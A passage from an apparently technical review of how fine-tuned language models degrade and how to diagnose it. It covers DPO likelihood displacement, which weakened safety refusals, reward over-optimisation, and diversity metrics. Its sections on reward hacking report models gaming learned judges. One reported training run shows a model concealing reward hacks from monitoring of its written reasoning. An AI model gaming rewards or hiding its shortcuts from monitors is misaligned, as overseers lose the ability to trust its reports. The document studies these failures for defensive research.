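| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% to 44% | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% to 3% | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% to 39% | Maybe, No, Never |

When the model was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability shifted mainly to variants such as "yes" in lower case or "Yes" with a leading space. This displacement is harmless because a user would get the same answer. But when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, much of the probability shifted to tokens with the opposite meaning. For example, a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" became more likely to say "Yes".

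The researchers found similar results without supervised fine-tuning, and with another preference loss, IPO. Displacement therefore does not require any of the factors in the earlier explanations, though each may make it worse.

### Why the opposite answer can gain

The explanation lies in how a model scores tokens. It summarises the text so far in a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, and it has another list, the unembedding, for each token in the vocabulary. To score a token, it multiplies the numbers in matching positions of the two lists and adds the results, which gives their inner product. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, so whatever the two unembeddings have in common cancels out.

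Suppose each word's unembedding has only two numbers, one for how negative the word is and one for how emphatic. "No" is (2, 0), "Never" is (3, 1) and "Yes" is (−2, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, −1), so training makes the hidden embedding less negative and less emphatic. Adding (−1, −1) to the hidden embedding lowers the score of "No" by 2 and "Never" by 4, but raises the score of "Yes" by 2.

| | Before | After |
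|---|---|---|
| Probability of "No" (preferred) | 80% | 22.5% |
| Probability of "Never" (rejected) | 15% | 0.6% |
| Probability of "Yes" | 5% | 76.9% |
| DPO loss, with β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The loss has improved because "No" is now 39 times as likely as "Never", up from about 5 times, but the model usually outputs "Yes". The example leaves out changes to the unembeddings, which training also adjusts.

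For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $S^+$ be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over all positions of the preferred answer, and $S^-$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES} = S^+\!\cdot S^- - \lVert S^+\rVert^2$$

A high CHES score means that making the rejected answer less likely will probably lower the preferred answer's probability by more than training raises it. Because the derivation makes the simplifying assumption that training can set hidden embeddings freely, the researchers tested the score empirically. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, by CHES score and trained on separate groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher a group's scores, the more probability its preferred answers lost, while in the low-scoring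 groups the preferred answers became more likely.

Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and a comparison of only the last hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement. CHES depends partly on length. Hidden embeddings of different answers nearly always have a positive inner product, so a long rejected answer adds more positive terms and tends to raise the score.

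### Safety training that weakened refusals

The same effect can defeat the purpose of the training. Razin and colleagues gave two chat models a set of unsafe requests and had each model write two answers per request. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or compliance, and the researchers marked the refusal as preferred. If both answers had the same label, a reward model chose between them. The researchers then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs.

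On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The training data did not reward helpfulness, which could otherwise have explained the drop.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Training therefore often lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another, much as it had with "Never" and "No", and that probability moved to answers that complied. Training separately on pairs of compliant answers caused the same harm.

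They compared two remedies. One added a supervised term, the ordinary cross-entropy on the preferred answer, which penalises any fall in its probability. This prevented the drop in refusals. The other kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and it raised refusals more than the supervised term. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals fell again with larger shares.

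Filtering worked well here because the dataset was full of near-duplicates, which may also have made the drop unusually large. Discarding at least 85% of the pairs would be a serious loss where good preference data are scarce. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there.

Some falls in probability correct an overestimate. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO step raises an answer's probability if the answer wins more comparisons than the model's probabilities imply, and lowers it if the answer wins fewer. An answer that people prefer 70% of the time should lose some probability if the model's probabilities imply 90%. Judging whether displacement is harmful therefore requires looking at the answers that gained probability.

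### Later tests and remedies

Displacement also appears on held-out pairs. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback and found that the average log probability of preferred answers fell on the test set as well. In one pair they examined, the preferred answer was "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the rejected one was "Dan got coke out of the cooler". Near-copies like these still produce an update, which acts mostly on the small difference between them. Identical answers would do no harm, because the difference in their log probabilities is always zero and so is the gradient.

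DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected answer's term in the loss by a factor slightly below 1. Under ordinary DPO, lowering the log probabilities of both answers by 10 leaves the loss unchanged. With $\beta=0.1$ and a factor of 0.9, the same fall reduces the difference inside the loss by 0.1, so the loss goes up. Preferred answers stay more likely than under DPO, but the gap between preferred and rejected answers grows less. With a factor close to 1, the gap is only slightly smaller than under DPO, and the resulting models did better than DPO-trained models on a test of conversation.

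Pipano and colleagues trace displacement to the KL penalty. The penalty sums $\pi_0(y)\,f(t)$ over all possible answers, where $t=\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$ and $f(t)=t\ln t$. Each answer's term is lowest when its probability has fallen to $1/e$ of its original value. This is harmless in the full sum, because the probabilities must add up to one and can't all fall together. But the DPO loss is also the correct loss for a different problem, in which the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. In that problem, the best model gives every answer in the dataset at most $1/e$, or 37%, of its original probability. The result assumes only that some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. It shows that the DPO loss allows displacement, but not that every DPO run must end in it.

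Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses $f(t)=(\ln t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t=1$. In effect, $\beta$ grows as an answer's probability falls, so a much smaller drop in probability is enough to make the loss low. If the preferred answer's probability doesn't change and $\beta=0.1$, DPO reaches a loss of 0.05 only when the rejected answer's probability falls to about $10^{-13}$ of its original value. SquaredPO reaches the same loss at about 8% of the original value. In tests on summaries of Reddit posts, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

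*ACPO* (2026) reports the same problem in a model trained on images and text, where the preferred answers' probability relative to the base model rose at first but declined markedly after step 1,000. Its remedy, like DPO-Shift, treats the two answers differently, so that most of the change falls on the rejected one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) instead looks for small parameter changes that make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, without computing gradients.

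### When a learned reward keeps rising

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it makes errors. Choosing answers with high predicted rewards selects both good answers and answers that the reward model overrates. These errors matter more as the search for high-reward answers becomes more intensive.

Suppose the reward model gives 999 in 1,000 answers a predicted reward equal to their quality, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other one in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the model and gets a predicted reward of 10, although its quality is −3. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest predicted reward.

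| Answers drawn | Average predicted reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.62 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 3.22 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 7.51 | −0.71 |

With 100 answers, the search usually selects a good one. With 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one exploits the flaw, and the search then always selects such an answer. The predicted reward rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect the decline.

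In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this over-optimisation in language models. Asking people to rate every answer would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the change in that score followed

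$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a-b\,d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. With $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, the best-of-n score peaks at 1 at a KL divergence of 4 nats, drops to 0.75 at 9 nats and returns to zero at 16. The KL divergence for best-of-n is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, so the peak comes when choosing the best of about 150 answers.

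More preference data delays the decline, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. If a developer has $M$ comparisons, each answer is relevant to a prompt with probability $p$, and the KL divergence is at most $K$, then the average gain in quality is at most

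$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The second limit holds because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers and give no information about the quality of any other. At best, they identify the best relevant answer among those $2M$, and the expected maximum of many draws from a bell curve grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. If every answer is relevant, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this limit by only 37%. Beyond a KL divergence of about $\ln(pM)$, the data can't support any further gain from optimisation.

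Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard and smaller models of up to 4 billion parameters as the learned rewards. A curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the highest quality reached. For the smallest model, a curve based on $\ln M$ fit about equally well. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a new one, and no humans judged the results.

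DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes studies in which models trained with DPO and related methods also got worse once their KL divergence from the base model became large.

Optimising an imperfect reward doesn't always make answers improve and then get worse. If a reward model overrates every answer by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, and best-of-n can't make the answers worse on average. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists other possible patterns, including steady improvement and an immediate decline. The outcome depends on whether the reward's errors favour the kinds of answers that optimisation makes more common.

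### Two judges that disagree

Many developers now use a language model as the judge. It checks each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on medical questions. Every 20 steps, two judges scored its answers to a separate medical test. GPT-4o-mini also supplied the reward in training, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, played no part in training.

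Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a second experiment, with science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak of 67.5%.

The stronger judge can also be wrong, but if it were only stricter by a fixed amount, its score would not fall while the other rose. The researchers also found that the trained model's answers had become more like templates, with the low entropy that reinforcement learning often produces. Many rubrics include a general criterion such as "well-organized", so a model that learns to open with a tidy list can earn that reward on almost any question.

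To make such shortcuts less reliable, they left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. They scored all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stayed comparable. Over steps 400 to 600, leaving out about half raised the stronger judge's average score from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. The method slowed the decline, but the science score still fell 16 points from its peak.

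Quality can also fall almost from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes GRPO training on legal reasoning, with these results at three early checkpoints:

| Training step | Reward | Correct on 84 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

By the end of training, the model's accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 percentage points. It went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on only 4. Yet its answers looked more professional, because they were on average 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

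The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007, so a low value doesn't rule out over-optimisation. However, training programs often log an average per token, and the total over a long answer can be much larger.

### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

An objective can also improve because the model stops mentioning the behaviour that the objective penalises. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example from Google, where a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

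Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

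If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement.

In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model discussed hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop discussing hacks, but weaker evidence that it caused the additional hacking, since reinforcement learning alone can increase hacking. Google cites the result as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

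## Which measurements tell the causes apart?

Many causes of worse output share symptoms. Repetitive text can come from the decoding rule, from training on generated data or from an over-optimised reward, and a fall in entropy can mean lost errors or lost alternatives. A developer therefore needs several tests, and it saves time to start with the cheap ones:

1. Confirm the decline on a large enough set of fixed prompts.
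2. Check the code and the prompt format.
3. Compare training loss with loss on held-out human text.
4. Generate outputs under several decoding rules.
5. Compare continuations of human text with continuations of the model's own text, at several lengths.
6. Score neighbouring checkpoints.
7. Measure variety and pass@k against the base model.
8. Track the log probabilities of preferred and rejected answers separately.
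9. Find out where the training data came from.

The order of these measurements can vary. Someone who has just run DPO, for example, can start with the log probabilities, because training programs usually log them.

### Is the decline real?

If a model answers $n$ questions and gets a share $p$ right, the 95% margin of error is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Near 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 16 percentage points for 36 questions, 4.4 for 500 and 3.1 for 1,000. Verma describes a search agent that scored 66.7% on a trivia test with about 36 questions, and 55.6% when the test had 500.

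Giving both checkpoints the same questions makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose that, out of 500 questions, the old checkpoint solves 30 that the new one misses, and the new one solves 14 that the old one misses. The gap is 3.2 points, which is within the margin of error for a single score. But if the checkpoints were equally good, the difference of 16 questions would have a standard error of about 6.6 questions ($\sqrt{44}$), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

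Attributing the decline to a training method takes more evidence, because scores also vary between repeated runs of the same method. Verma calculates that if those scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference between methods takes about 16 runs per method, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 99.

Test settings can also create or hide a decline. In one of Verma's comparisons, a trained 14-billion-parameter model scored 16.7 points above its baseline under greedy decoding but 23.6 points below it with thinking mode on. Another model seemed broken because the test cut off its answers at 512 tokens. If format errors are common in testing but absent in training, the two probably use different prompt templates.

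A model's default settings can affect measurements of its output. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, repeatedly trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on its own text, using the model's default configuration, which mildly penalizes repetition. With this penalty, the text lost 59% of its distinct words, yet one entropy measure of its word frequencies rose by 0.47 bits. Without it, the text lost 86% of its distinct words and the same measure fell by 1.18 bits.

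### Loss on human text and on rare cases

A developer who trains on generated data needs three held-out sets: new text from the same generator, human text from the original source, and human text from elsewhere. If loss rises on the generated text, the model is probably memorising. If loss falls on the generated text but rises on human text, the training data have moved away from human writing. Measuring a fixed reference model's loss on each round of training data also helps. If that loss falls, the data have probably become easier to predict.

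The average can still hide damage to the tail. To measure loss on rare cases, a developer selects a set $R$ of positions in the human text, such as those where the next word is a rare name, and averages only over them:

$$L_R = -\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t\in R}\log q(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

If 1% of positions are rare and their loss rises from 6 to 9 nats, while the loss elsewhere falls by 0.05 nats, the average loss still falls by about 0.02 nats. The developer should choose $R$ by word counts or subject, not by where the base model did badly. Some of the base model's worst errors are due to chance in its training, so a later model would do better on them even if it had not improved overall.

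Loss on rare cases shows whether a model can still predict them, but not whether it still generates them. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) estimates the probability that a rare group's share of the output will drop below a chosen fraction of its original share within a given number of training rounds. For example, if 2% of medical records concern a rare disease and the chosen fraction is half, it estimates the probability that the disease's share of generated records will drop below 1%. This estimate requires a reliable way to recognise the group in generated text.

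### Changing how the model generates

Comparing greedy decoding, nucleus sampling and sampling from all tokens takes only a few minutes. If outputs loop only under greedy decoding, the likelihood trap is the probable cause. If they are incoherent only when the model samples from all tokens, the unlikely tokens are the problem. The base model needs the same test for comparison.

A developer can test for compounding errors by having the model write 100 tokens after human-written passages of 50, 200 and 800 tokens, and having judges rate those 100 tokens. In a second condition, the model starts from 50 human-written tokens and extends the passage to 200 or 800 tokens itself before writing the 100 tokens to be rated.

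Suppose ratings of the model's continuations stay near 4 out of 5 after human text, but drop to 3.1 at 200 tokens and 2.2 at 800 after its own text. The model is having trouble with its own text. If both ratings drop equally, the model is weak on long inputs. Loops produce the same gap as compounding errors, so the test should use random sampling and count looping outputs separately. Ratings are also limited because a sensible continuation of a confused passage may still look confused. For tasks with checkable steps, replacing the model's earlier mistakes with correct answers is a cleaner test.

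Scoring complete answers from about five neighbouring checkpoints shows whether quality is drifting or fluctuating. If the scores swing by more than the margin of error, averaging the checkpoints' weights should give steadier results.

### Counting words and phrases

The simplest measure of repetition is the share of outputs that end in a loop. Distinct-n measures repeated phrases more generally:

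$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-word sequences}}$$

The text "round and round and round and" contains five two-word sequences, but only two distinct ones, so its distinct-2 is 0.4. The repetition rate rep-4 is 1 minus distinct-4.

These measures depend on length, because a longer text has more chances to reuse words. In one of Srivastava's experiments, the share of distinct words within 100-word windows rose from 0.746 to 0.841, while the text as a whole lost 43% of its distinct words. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends reporting text length and suggests cutting all texts to the same length. It also recommends the compression ratio, a file's original size divided by its compressed size, which is higher for repetitive text.

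Self-BLEU measures overlap between outputs. BLEU multiplies a penalty $b$ for short texts by the geometric mean of $P_1$ to $P_4$, where $P_n$ is the share of a text's $n$-word sequences that also occur in reference texts:

$$\text{BLEU} = b\,(P_1P_2P_3P_4)^{1/4}$$

Self-BLEU scores each output using the other outputs as references and averages the results, so higher values mean less variety. The score depends on how a developer splits the text. Srivastava found no consistent change in self-BLEU when texts were split at line breaks, but a fall in all five runs when the same texts were split into 50-token windows.

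Word frequencies can also show whether a few words dominate. If $p_i$ is the share of word $i$, collision entropy is

$$H_2 = -\log_2\sum_i p_i^2$$

The sum is the chance that two words drawn at random from the text are the same. Common words affect it most, so $H_2$ can rise even as rare words disappear.

All these counts treat nonsense and paraphrases as variety. Karouzos and colleagues found that stories from Olmo 3's Think model used more varied phrases than the base model's but were more similar to one another. A length-adjusted count of distinct phrases rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think model, while the average distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

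### Measuring variety of meaning

The average embedding distance between $n$ answers with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_n$ is

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr)$$

The Vendi Score turns similarity into an effective number of different answers. It takes the table of similarities between all pairs, divides it by $n$, finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and computes

$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Bigr)$$

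If two of three answers are identical and the third has nothing in common with them, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is 1.9. Karouzos and colleagues found that the average score for 16 answers fell from about 3.4 for the base model to 1.8 after all training stages.

Automatic diversity measures vary in how well they agree with human judgement. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the Vendi Score agreed with the human majority 87% of the time about sets of idea proposals. But in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), embedding distance matched people's ranking of methods less well than a diversity score designed for stories. People may also give badly written stories lower variety scores, so the human ratings may not measure variety alone.

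*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared phrase counts, embeddings and ratings by a language model. The three measures mostly agreed on which methods gave more varied or original outputs, but agreed less about individual outputs. Phrase counts approached their maximum when the language model rated variety at only 2 or 3 out of 5, while embedding distance kept rising. Embeddings are therefore better than phrase counts for comparing sets that are already fairly varied.

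Embeddings can miss contradictions because "the answer is 12" and "the answer is 13" have very similar embeddings. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning, embedding distance on mathematics stayed the same, but a model trained to detect contradictions found more contradictions. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) lists an alternative that groups answers by whether they imply one another and measures variety across the groups.

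### Token entropy and pass@k

Token entropy, averaged over positions, is

$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_v q(v\mid x_{<t})\ln q(v\mid x_{<t})$$

Entropy is best measured on both fixed human text and the model's own outputs. In the model's outputs, a few long loops can pull the average down, because entropy inside a loop is close to zero. On fixed text, falling entropy can give an early warning. In *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026), entropy also fell before accuracy when an image classifier repeatedly trained on its own labels. To find out what the model has lost, a developer also needs to measure variety among correct answers.

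Pass@k helps to show whether the loss of variety has a practical cost. If a developer draws $n$ answers to a problem and $c$ are correct, the unbiased estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If one of ten sampled answers is correct, the estimated chance of getting at least one correct answer in $k=5$ attempts is 50%. Substituting the observed 10% success rate for $s$ in $1-(1-s)^k$ gives only 41%, and this method's estimates are too low on average. The same $n$ sampled answers can be used to estimate the chance for every $k$ up to $n$. Comparisons with the base model need the same token limit for both models and a confidence band for the whole curve.

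### SIGMA

*SIGMA* tracks how many directions a model's outputs occupy in embedding space. It takes $n$ outputs with embeddings $v_1,\dots,v_n$ of $m$ numbers each and forms the Gram matrix $G=\sum_j v_jv_j^{\top}$. Its main measure is

$$U = \ln\det(G+\delta I)-m\ln n$$

The determinant is the product of the matrix's eigenvalues, so it shrinks when the outputs stop varying in some direction. The small constant $\delta$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero, and the last term corrects for the number of outputs. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works without access to its parameters.

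The researchers tested it on OPT-125m, which trained only on its own continuations of technical documentation for 50 generations. They asked the same questions after each generation and used 384-dimensional embeddings.

| | Restarting from the original model | Continuing from the latest model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in $U$ | −151 | −1,537 |
| Distinct-2, start to end | 0.73 to 0.33 | 0.72 to 0.25 |

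Averaged over the 384 dimensions, a change of −151 means that the geometric mean of the eigenvalues fell by about a third, and a change of −1,537 means that it fell by about 98%. The final distinct-2 values differ much less, so SIGMA distinguished the two loops more clearly than distinct-2 did.

It is less clear how well SIGMA would work as an alarm. In the continuing run, $U$ had changed by −656 at generation 11 but only −266 at generation 16, which could look like a recovery. The paper also proposes a second, more conservative measure, which it describes as staying near zero in this run, but its table shows a jump to +1,921 at generation 19. The evidence comes from one small model, one subject and one reported run per setting, with no human ratings.

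*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends tracking rare cases, distinct-n and entropy in every round of self-training, and setting alarm thresholds. The responses it suggests to an alarm include raising the temperature and relaxing top-p or top-k. Srivastava's results support relaxing truncation more than raising the temperature. With GPT-2 and a top-p of 0.6, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.18 reduced the loss of collision entropy from 1.49 to 1.26 bits, which a developer who watched only entropy would have seen as an improvement. But perplexity on human text ended at 37.3 times its starting value, compared with 11.6 times at a temperature of 1. Without truncation, also at a temperature of 1, it ended at 3.8 times.

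### Comparing outputs with human text

Variety is only useful if the text is also plausible. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, combine the two in one score:

1. Collect several thousand human texts and as many generated ones.
2. Convert each text into an embedding and sort all the embeddings into groups, by default 500.
3. Let $p$ be the distribution of human texts over the groups and $q$ the distribution of generated ones.
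4. Form mixtures $r_\lambda=\lambda p+(1-\lambda)q$ for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and plot the points

$$\left(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|r_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|r_\lambda)}\right)$$

MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve, usually with $c=5$. It is 1 when the two distributions match and close to 0 when they hardly overlap. The first coordinate falls when the model writes things people would not, and the second falls when it omits things people do write. The mixtures keep both coordinates usable when the KL divergence between the two distributions is infinite. In the earlier example of a model that never produces half of its source, the forward KL drops from infinity to 0.14 when an even mixture replaces the model.

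A simpler method compares the perplexity of generated and human text under a fixed reference model. The table shows both measures for the largest GPT-2 model. The first 15% of the specially constructed text consists of random tokens, and the rest consists of tokens chosen to bring the text's perplexity close to that of human text.

| Text | Perplexity gap from human text | MAUVE | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
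| Greedy decoding | 11.3 | 0.02 | – |
| Sampling from all tokens | 19.3 | 0.88 | 9.0 |
| Nucleus sampling | 1.5 | 0.94 | 15.7 |
| Specially constructed | 0.05 | 0.06 | – |

Average perplexity ranks greedy text above sampled text, and the constructed text above both. MAUVE avoids both mistakes. Across eight combinations of GPT-2 size and sampling method, its rank correlation with ratings of how human the text seemed was 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the perplexity gap, 0.74 for distinct-4, 0.60 for self-BLEU and −0.17 for repetition. None of the eight combinations used greedy decoding, where a repetition measure would be most useful.

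MAUVE compares whole collections of text, so it can't identify individual bad answers. It may group fluent false statements with true ones. It also gives a lower score to any text unlike the human sample, even if readers would prefer that text, so the human sample has to represent what the model should write.

Reference-model perplexity is more useful when a developer looks at both tails, because both can grow while the average stays normal. The developer can count the generated texts that fall outside the 5th and 95th percentiles for human texts of the same length. If, for example, those percentiles are 12 and 60, and 30% of outputs fall below 12, many are probably repetitive or formulaic; if 30% are above 60, many may be incoherent or about subjects that were rare in the reference model's training data. This check still misses fluent errors, and it would miss the specially constructed text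 unless the developer also measured shorter stretches.

### Log probabilities and the source of the data

After preference training, a developer should plot the log probabilities of preferred and rejected answers separately, using pairs the model did not train on. Both the total and the average per token are useful, because long answers can dominate the total. If both answers lose probability, the developer should then sample new answers to see which ones gained it.

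The source of the training data takes longest to check if nobody kept records. For generated data, the useful records are the model, sampling settings, filters and random seeds. When the source is unknown, statistical screening may help. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, screen a collection with three features:

- variety of words, which they expect to be lower in generated text
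- how steeply the frequency of phrases drops from common to rare ones, which they expect to be steeper
- disagreement among three small language models about how predictable the text is, which they expect to be lower

Let $f$ be the three values for the collection, and let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be their mean and covariance in known human text. The score is the Mahalanobis distance

$$s=\sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}$$

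If the features were uncorrelated, a collection two standard deviations from normal on one feature and one standard deviation from normal on each of the other two would have a distance of $\sqrt{4+1+1}$, or about 2.4. The distance is unsigned, so an unusually rich vocabulary raises it as much as an unusually poor one.

In the first test, the researchers mixed clean sentences with handwritten repetitive ones in 36 small collections. The combined score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the share of repetitive text, while word variety alone reached 0.97. In another test, with 12 clean and 12 generated documents per model, a generated document scored higher than a clean one 82% to 96% of the time, even after the researchers removed any scoring model from the same family as the generator.

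SynthSentry's false alarm rate depended heavily on which documents were used to set its threshold. The target was 5%, but SynthSentry wrongly flagged up to 21% of clean documents when the threshold came from the same 15 documents used to fit the score. Using a separate set of 100 documents reduced this to between 4% and 7%. But most of these "human" documents came from templates, and Myakala and colleagues did not test text from repeated self-training. The three language models also needed at least 3,700 hours on one processor core per billion tokens. SynthSentry is a plausible way to choose documents for closer inspection, but the evidence does not support deleting documents based on their scores.

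### From cause to readings

The table lists the readings each cause usually produces, another explanation that fits them, and a test to separate the two.

| Cause | Expected readings | Other explanation | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Training loss falls, loss on new text from the same source rises | Overconfidence without worse choices | Share of wrong top predictions |
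| Leaked targets | Both losses very low, generated text is gibberish | Unusually predictable data | Change the last token and see whether earlier predictions change |
| Format mismatch | Normal losses, bad outputs only on the server | Forgetting | Compare the exact token sequences |
| Forgetting | New task improves, older abilities decline | Temporary dip | Repeat older tests at later checkpoints |
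| Compounding errors | Quality falls as the model's own text gets longer | Weakness on long inputs | Human text of the same length |
| Likelihood trap | Loops or empty outputs under greedy decoding or beam search | A damaged model | Random sampling, and the base model under greedy decoding |
| Model collapse | Loss falls on generated text and rises on human text, rare cases disappear | Adaptation to a new subject | Equal training on human text about that subject |
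| Narrowing in fine-tuning | Answers more alike, pass@1 steady or higher | Fewer mistakes | Variety among correct answers to the same problems |
| Entropy collapse | Reward and pass@1 rise, entropy falls, pass@k may fall | Narrowing in earlier fine-tuning | Measure before and after each stage |
| Likelihood displacement | Preference loss and preferred answers' log probability both fall | Harmless change of wording | Sample answers and see what gained probability |
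| Over-optimised reward | Training reward rises, an independent score falls | A faulty independent judge | Blind human ratings or checkable answers |

### Four invented runs

The numbers in these four runs are illustrations, not results.

A story model's loss on held-out human text has improved from 2.50 to 2.41 nats, but 60% of its greedy outputs end in loops, compared with 58% of the base model's. At a temperature of 1, only 1% of its stories end in loops, and readers rate the stories sampled at that temperature slightly higher than the base model's. Training has therefore not caused the loops, and the developer can change the decoding rule. If loops at a temperature of 1 had risen from 1% to 20%, the model itself would need fixing.

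A second model has trained for three rounds on its own text. Training loss has fallen from 2.6 to 1.9, and loss on new generated text is also 1.9, so memorisation is unlikely. But loss on held-out human text has risen from 2.7 to 3.2. A fixed reference model's loss on the training data has fallen from 2.8 to 2.1, which suggests the data have become easier to predict. To test whether a change of subject caused the rise, the developer trains a copy of the original model on human text about the same subjects as the generated text, for the same number of updates. The copy's loss on held-out human text ends at 2.6. The generated data are therefore the likely cause, and the developer can restore the human data and test again.

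Reinforcement learning has raised a mathematics model's reward, and its pass@1 on 500 held-out problems has risen from 40% to 58%. Entropy has fallen from 0.45 to 0.04, and pass@64 from 85% to 80%. The higher pass@1 makes reward hacking an unlikely explanation. Nearly all answers finish within the token limit, so the limit doesn't explain the lower pass@64. With 64 answers per problem, the trained model fails on 37 problems that the base model solved and solves 12 that the base model didn't. On most of the 37, its answers agree on one wrong result. This suggests that entropy collapse has reduced the number of problems the model can solve in 64 attempts, although users who see only one answer are still better off.

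In a DPO run with $\beta=0.1$, a typical pair's loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.26. The preferred answer's log probability has gone from −120 to −128 and the rejected answer's from −125 to −145. Both are less likely, so this is likelihood displacement, but the log probabilities don't show whether it is harmful. The developer samples 500 answers each from the starting model and the current one, and finds that the share answering the question has dropped from 88% to 79%. Most of the additional failures are vague replies that resemble neither answer in the pairs, so the displacement is harmful here. If the new answers had been good but worded differently, the developer could have left the model alone.

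### When the measures disagree

One of Srivastava's experiments shows how hard it can be to tell the causes apart in a real case. Srivastava trained GPT-2 on its own text for nine generations, sampling at temperature 1 without truncation. The table compares the last generation with the original model, using averages over five runs.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Distinct-2 | +0.024 |
| Rep-4 | 0.000 |
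| Self-BLEU | −0.019 |
| Number of distinct words | −43% |
| Collision entropy | +0.94 bits |
| Perplexity on a held-out novel | 3.8 times as high |

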